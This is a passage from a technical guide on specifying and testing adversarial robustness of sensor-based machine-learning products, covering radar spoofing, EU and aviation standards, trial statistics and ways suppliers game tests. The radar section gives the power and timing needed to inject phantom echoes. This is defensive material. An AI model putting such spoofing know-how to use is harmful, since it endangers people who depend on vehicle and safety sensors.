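An 8/255 limit on the map has the opposite fault. If software stores the map as an 8-bit picture covering 60 dB, each cell can change by only 1.9 dB. Raising an empty cell by 15 dB means changing it by 64 levels, so the limit excludes the phantom but allows separate changes to all 32,768 cells. At the third stage, the detected points have the same problem as a lidar cloud, because their number changes from frame to frame.

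Power restrains a radar attacker even less than a radio jammer. A genuine echo weakens on the way to the object and again on the way back, while a false one travels only one way. To match the echo of an object at distance R, an attacker at distance D needs to radiate

P × A × D² / (4π × R⁴)

where P is the power that the radar radiates towards the object and A is the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. For a radar that radiates 10 W, a car with a cross-section of 10 m² at 100 m, and an attacker 20 m away, the answer is about 0.03 mW. The attacker's difficulty lies in copying the chirp and its timing. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the phantom by 1.5 m.

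A radar requirement could therefore limit the number of false echoes, their strength relative to a real car's, and the accuracy of their timing. The tester would add the false echoes to recorded raw samples, then run both Fourier transforms, the detector and the model on the result. Attacks that hide a real object need a separate test, using either a jamming signal that raises the noise across the map or a reflector in the scene. If the product also has a camera, the tester should include attacks on both sensors at once. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* attacks only one sensor at a time.

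## Writing the limit into a standard, an approval or a purchase

A limit binds a supplier only when a law, a standard or a contract includes it. European law requires some AI products to be robust but does not set a perturbation limit. Aviation regulators expect applicants to define their own. A buyer who wants a particular limit will probably have to write it into the contract.

### What the EU AI Act requires

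Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't specify a perturbation norm, perturbation budget or pass rate. It treats errors, faults and inconsistencies as robustness issues and adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue. A supplier might therefore have to present evidence about sensor drift under robustness and evidence about sounds an attacker plays through a loudspeaker under cybersecurity.

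Harmonised standards should supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request. If a supplier follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, so following it creates no presumption that a product meets the Act's robustness requirements.

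Work on a separate robustness standard has only recently started. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and the planned number DIN EN 18229-5. Robustness seems to have belonged to Part 2 of the series before then. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a transparency standard. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a European standards project, titles Part 2 "Transparency" and lists accuracy as Part 4. A buyer who cites Part 2 for robustness could end up with a contract that requires transparency documents instead.

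The cybersecurity standard is further along than the robustness standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Article 15 lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so any limit on deliberate perturbations could appear in this standard instead of the robustness standard.

The duties for many high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 and, for certain AI-enabled products, in August 2028, according to TechRadar's *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*. In Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), the legal consultant Andres Ojaver attributes the delay partly to slow work on harmonised standards. The standards bodies had already adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up that work, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision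 to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about the drafting, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Until a standard on robustness appears, suppliers have to decide what "appropriate" means and be ready to defend their choice.

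The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods (proof techniques such as bound propagation), according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Its stated scope does not include how large a perturbation a product must withstand.

### What aviation regulators expect

EASA's guidance comes closer to a rule for choosing the limit. In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA expects applicants to define and document acceptable levels of stability and robustness. The perturbations in a stability test should represent the product's operational design domain, the conditions it has to work in. An applicant who copied 8/255 from image research would therefore have to show that it represents the disturbances the sensor will encounter.

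EASA uses "stability" for the effect of ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for performance in adverse conditions, such as fog in front of a camera. It also expects "adversarial" test cases, which it defines as cases that do not come from the written requirements but may still affect the model's behaviour, so they need not involve an attacker. ISO/IEC standards tend to use "robustness" for both ordinary and adverse inputs, so a contract should define the word.

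From 2022 to 2024, three contractors investigated for EASA how applicants could meet these objectives, in a project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), compared three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical: field trials, benchmarks, expert review | Examines the working system | Gives less confidence, so it may suit only less critical uses |
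| Statistical: performance measured on a large test set | Suits tests of stability | No sample can cover every possible input |
| Formal: mathematical proof | Gives the strongest guarantees | Usually covers only the surroundings of individual inputs |

Galibert and colleagues recommend combining them. Numalis, one of the contractors, sells formal analysis software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the summary does openly state the limits of such tools. In the conference abstract *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects formal methods to play a large role in putting machine learning on aircraft. If Kirov is right, more suppliers will need limits that a proof tool can use.

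One MLEAP test case, a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, defined its noise condition without a norm. The target was a word error rate of 10%, and slides from EASA (2024) give the acceptable noise condition as a PESQ score of 3.8. PESQ compares a recording with a clean version to estimate how listeners would rate its quality, on a scale that ends at about 4.5. The score is a sensible way to describe background noise but a poor limit on an attacker, because a perturbation that listeners can't hear would hardly lower it.

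The aviation industry is also writing its own standard, to be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The draft described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that do not learn during use, and it excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. It also excludes information security and treats sensors as hardware that fails at random, so a supplier could probably follow it without testing for signal injection, in which an attacker chooses the tone deliberately. EUROCAE lists a separate report on information security, which is also a draft.

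The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides case by case. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the FAA expects applicants to write requirements for several properties of the model, including sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The FAA has also criticised the draft standard for emphasising how developers build a model more than how the finished model performs.

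In an early case, the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because it was low-risk, so the agreement may be a poor guide to what the FAA would require of a network that detects obstacles.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act (EASA, 2026). It also released a third issue of the Concept Paper, which is open for comment until 12 August 2026 and which EASA describes as the last issue planned under its current roadmap.

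### Which pass mark to use

A buyer could adopt an image budget, derive a limit from the sensor, or require a physical test against named attacks.

An image budget such as 8/255 is the cheapest limit to test. The attack software is free, nobody has to visit the site, and the supplier can test each new version overnight. If robust accuracy drops from 70% to 50% after an update, the supplier knows something has gone wrong, even if the budget doesn't match any real attack. But scores are comparable only between models that scale their inputs the same way, and suppliers of pressure sensors or microphones have no common scale.

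A limit derived from the sensor takes more work. Someone has to measure the noise floor, estimate the attacker's reach and calculate how the limit changes through the signal chain. The buyer can then give competing suppliers the same limit in pascals or kelvin, and a supplier can try to prove that the model meets it. The main weakness is the description of the attacker. A supplier who writes it may assume a small loudspeaker far from the sensor, which makes the limit easier to meet.

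A physical test exposes the whole product to the attack, so it can reveal effects that nobody thought to model, such as a resonance in the housing. The result is also easy to understand, because the alarm either sounds or it doesn't. But each retest needs equipment, staff and a test site. A supplier who knows the list of attacks can also design a defence against those alone. For example, lidars with pulse fingerprinting resisted one kind of laser attack until Sato and colleagues changed how they fired the laser.

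| | Image budget | Limit derived from the sensor | Physical test against named attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Good between versions of one model, poor between products with different scaling | Good between products for the same site | Good if testers use the same equipment and distances |
| Cost | Some computing time | Measurements first, then computing time | Equipment, staff and a site for every retest |
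| Resistance to gaming | Low, because the supplier can choose the scale | Fairly high if the buyer describes the attacker | Fairly high if the tester varies the attacks |
| Risk of false assurance | High, because the budget may not match any attacker | Moderate, because an attacker may use another kind of energy | Moderate, because an attacker may use a method not on the list |

For most sensor products, the best pass mark is the limit derived from the sensor, with a smaller physical test to confirm that the calculations hold for the finished product. The image budget is still useful to the supplier during development, but the buyer should not use it to decide whether to accept the product.

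If the attack is easy to reproduce and the sensor is hard to model, the physical test should count for more. For example, a tester can put on a coat with insulating patches and walk past a thermal camera. When nobody can reproduce the attack safely or cheaply, the buyer has to rely more on the calculated limit.

### A weak requirement and a repaired one

For the hospital pressure monitor described earlier, a weak requirement would be:

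"The classifier shall be robust to adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255."

The supplier can choose the scale to which 8/255 applies. Because the monitor's software rescales each window, 8/255 at the model's input corresponds to about 0.016 Pa in a quiet window with a standard deviation of 0.5 Pa. If the sensor measures from −50 to 50 Pa and the supplier applies 8/255 to that range instead, the limit becomes 3.1 Pa. The attacker's loudspeaker can produce 1 Pa at the sensor, so the same wording allows a test 64 times too weak or three times too strong.

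The sentence also sets no pass rate, and it allows a model that refuses to answer whenever it detects a disturbance.

The repaired requirement uses the same invented measurements as before:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One person in the corridor, at least 4 m from the sensor, with a loudspeaker that produces up to 20 Pa peak at 1 m. This person wants a leak to go unreported and has a copy of the model, but cannot reach the sensor, its cable or its software. |
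| Entry point | The air at the sensor opening |
| Unit and size | A steady tone of up to 1 Pa peak, at any frequency from 20 to 200 Hz and with any timing |
| Operating conditions | Normal sensor noise, a calibration error of up to 0.5 Pa, every ventilation setting that the hospital uses, and any leak at least as large as the reference leak in the test plan |
| Error that counts | The room leaks and the alarm has not sounded within 10 seconds. If the model gives no answer, this counts as an error unless the product sounds the alarm. |
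| Required rate | The product misses fewer than 1% of leaks at the most harmful tone that the tester finds |
| False alarms | Fewer than one per 30 days in a sealed room without an attack, with the same software and settings |
| Confidence | 95% for both rates |
| Retest | After any change to the model, preprocessing, sensor, tube or alarm settings, after any change that lets an attacker come closer than 4 m, after anyone publishes a relevant new attack, and at least every two years |

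The requirement counts missed alarms instead of wrong labels because one wrong label does little harm if the next few are right. It also limits false alarms because otherwise a monitor that sounded constantly would meet it. It assumes the attacker has a copy of the model because the hospital can't rule out someone extracting one from a discarded monitor.

The retest clause covers preprocessing because a software update can change how a tone reaches the model without changing the model itself. EASA's Concept Paper similarly requires applicants to assess whether compression steps, such as reducing numerical precision, alter the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that, under EASA's approach, an applicant who moves a model to different hardware must analyse which assurance objectives need reassessing.

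The description of the attacker deliberately excludes other threats. Someone who can reach the cable could replace the readings altogether, so the hospital would need a separate requirement to address that, such as a locked enclosure or cryptographic protection of the data.

### How many trials the test needs

Suppose the product misses a share p of leaks. The chance that it catches the leak in every one of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a p of 1%, this chance falls below 5% when

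n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So 299 trials without a missed leak support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If the tester wants to allow one or two failures, the test needs more trials:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail | Trials if two may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
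| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A test that allows no failures often rejects good products. A monitor that misses 0.5% of leaks, half the permitted rate, would fail the 299-trial test 78% of the time. It would fail a 628-trial test that allows two failures 61% of the time. The tester has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures before the test starts, because extending a test after a failure raises the chance of passing a bad product.

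The trials also have to be independent. The monitor labels one window per second, so a five-minute tone produces 300 windows. These are closer to one trial than to 300, because they share the same leak, ventilation setting and calibration error. For each trial, the tester should stop the tone, seal the room, change the conditions and create a new leak. At two minutes per trial, 299 trials take about ten hours. The trials should include several monitors, because testing only one can't show how much monitors differ.

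Checking the false-alarm limit takes less effort but more time. If false alarms occur independently, 90 days without a false alarm support a rate below one per 30 days at 95% confidence. The hospital could instead run nine monitors for ten days, provided the rooms are typical.

A low average failure rate can hide a weakness that an attacker would exploit. Suppose a monitor fails only for tones between 119.5 and 120.5 Hz. A tester who picks frequencies at random from 20 to 200 Hz would find that the monitor misses 0.56% of leaks, which is within the 1% limit, but an attacker who knows to use a frequency in that band succeeds every time.

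The repaired requirement therefore applies the 1% limit to the most harmful tone the tester finds. To look for it, the tester can add tones to recorded readings and run the product's software on the results. The tester can then carry out the 299 physical trials at that frequency. If several tones look equally harmful, each needs its own 299 trials. The search might still miss the worst tone, so the test report should list the frequencies and timings searched.

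Even a perfect result covers only the attacks and conditions that the tester sampled. The 299 trials with a loudspeaker provide no evidence about attacks that send radio waves into the sensor's wiring, and 3,000 trials with the same loudspeaker would provide none either.

### How a supplier can pass without being robust

Some of these methods are deliberate cheating, but many result from ordinary choices about how to run a test:

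| How the product passes | How an assessor can notice |
|---|---|
| The supplier uses a weak attack, for example with too few steps or with gradients that the model hides. | Run the same attack on an undefended model, where it should succeed easily. Remove the limit on a digital attack and check that the success rate reaches 100%. Add an attack that needs no gradients. |
| The supplier states the limit after rescaling, where it allows only a tiny physical change. | Convert the limit to physical units for the quietest and loudest inputs. |
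| The model refuses to answer under attack, and the supplier leaves refusals out of the results. | Check that correct answers, errors and refusals add up to the number of trials. |
| The supplier lowers the detection threshold for the attack test, so that the product reports almost everything. | Run the attack test and the false-alarm test with the same settings. |
| The supplier reports an average that hides a weak class or operating condition or, as in the ATLAS lidar tests, phantom objects. | Ask for results by class, distance and operating condition, and for a separate count of phantoms. |
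| The test inputs are easy, or the supplier also used them in training. | Use recordings that the supplier has never seen. |
| The supplier tests a different version, such as the model before compression. | Take a product from normal stock and compare its software with the tested version. |
| The supplier repeats the test until the product passes. | Agree the test plan in advance and require a log of every run. |

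Leaving out refusals can greatly change the reported failure rate. Suppose a monitor sounds the alarm in 180 of 300 attacked trials and gives no answer in the other 120. A supplier that counts only the trials with an answer can report no missed leaks in 180 trials. The repaired requirement counts the 120 refusals as failures, so the failure rate is 40%.

Repeated testing is harder to detect because each report can be accurate. A product that misses exactly 1% of leaks has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If the supplier runs the test ten times, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%.

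Reusing test data causes a similar problem. If a developer adjusts a model after seeing its test results, the model may improve only on those recordings. EASA's Concept Paper warns that such changes may invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new, independent set.

Most of these checks require access to the product and the raw results, which a supplier may refuse after the sale. EASA suggests that aviation authorities settle early which documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what may need independent assessment. A private buyer can do the same with a contract that gives it the right to test a product from stock, see the log of every run and have an independent laboratory repeat the test.
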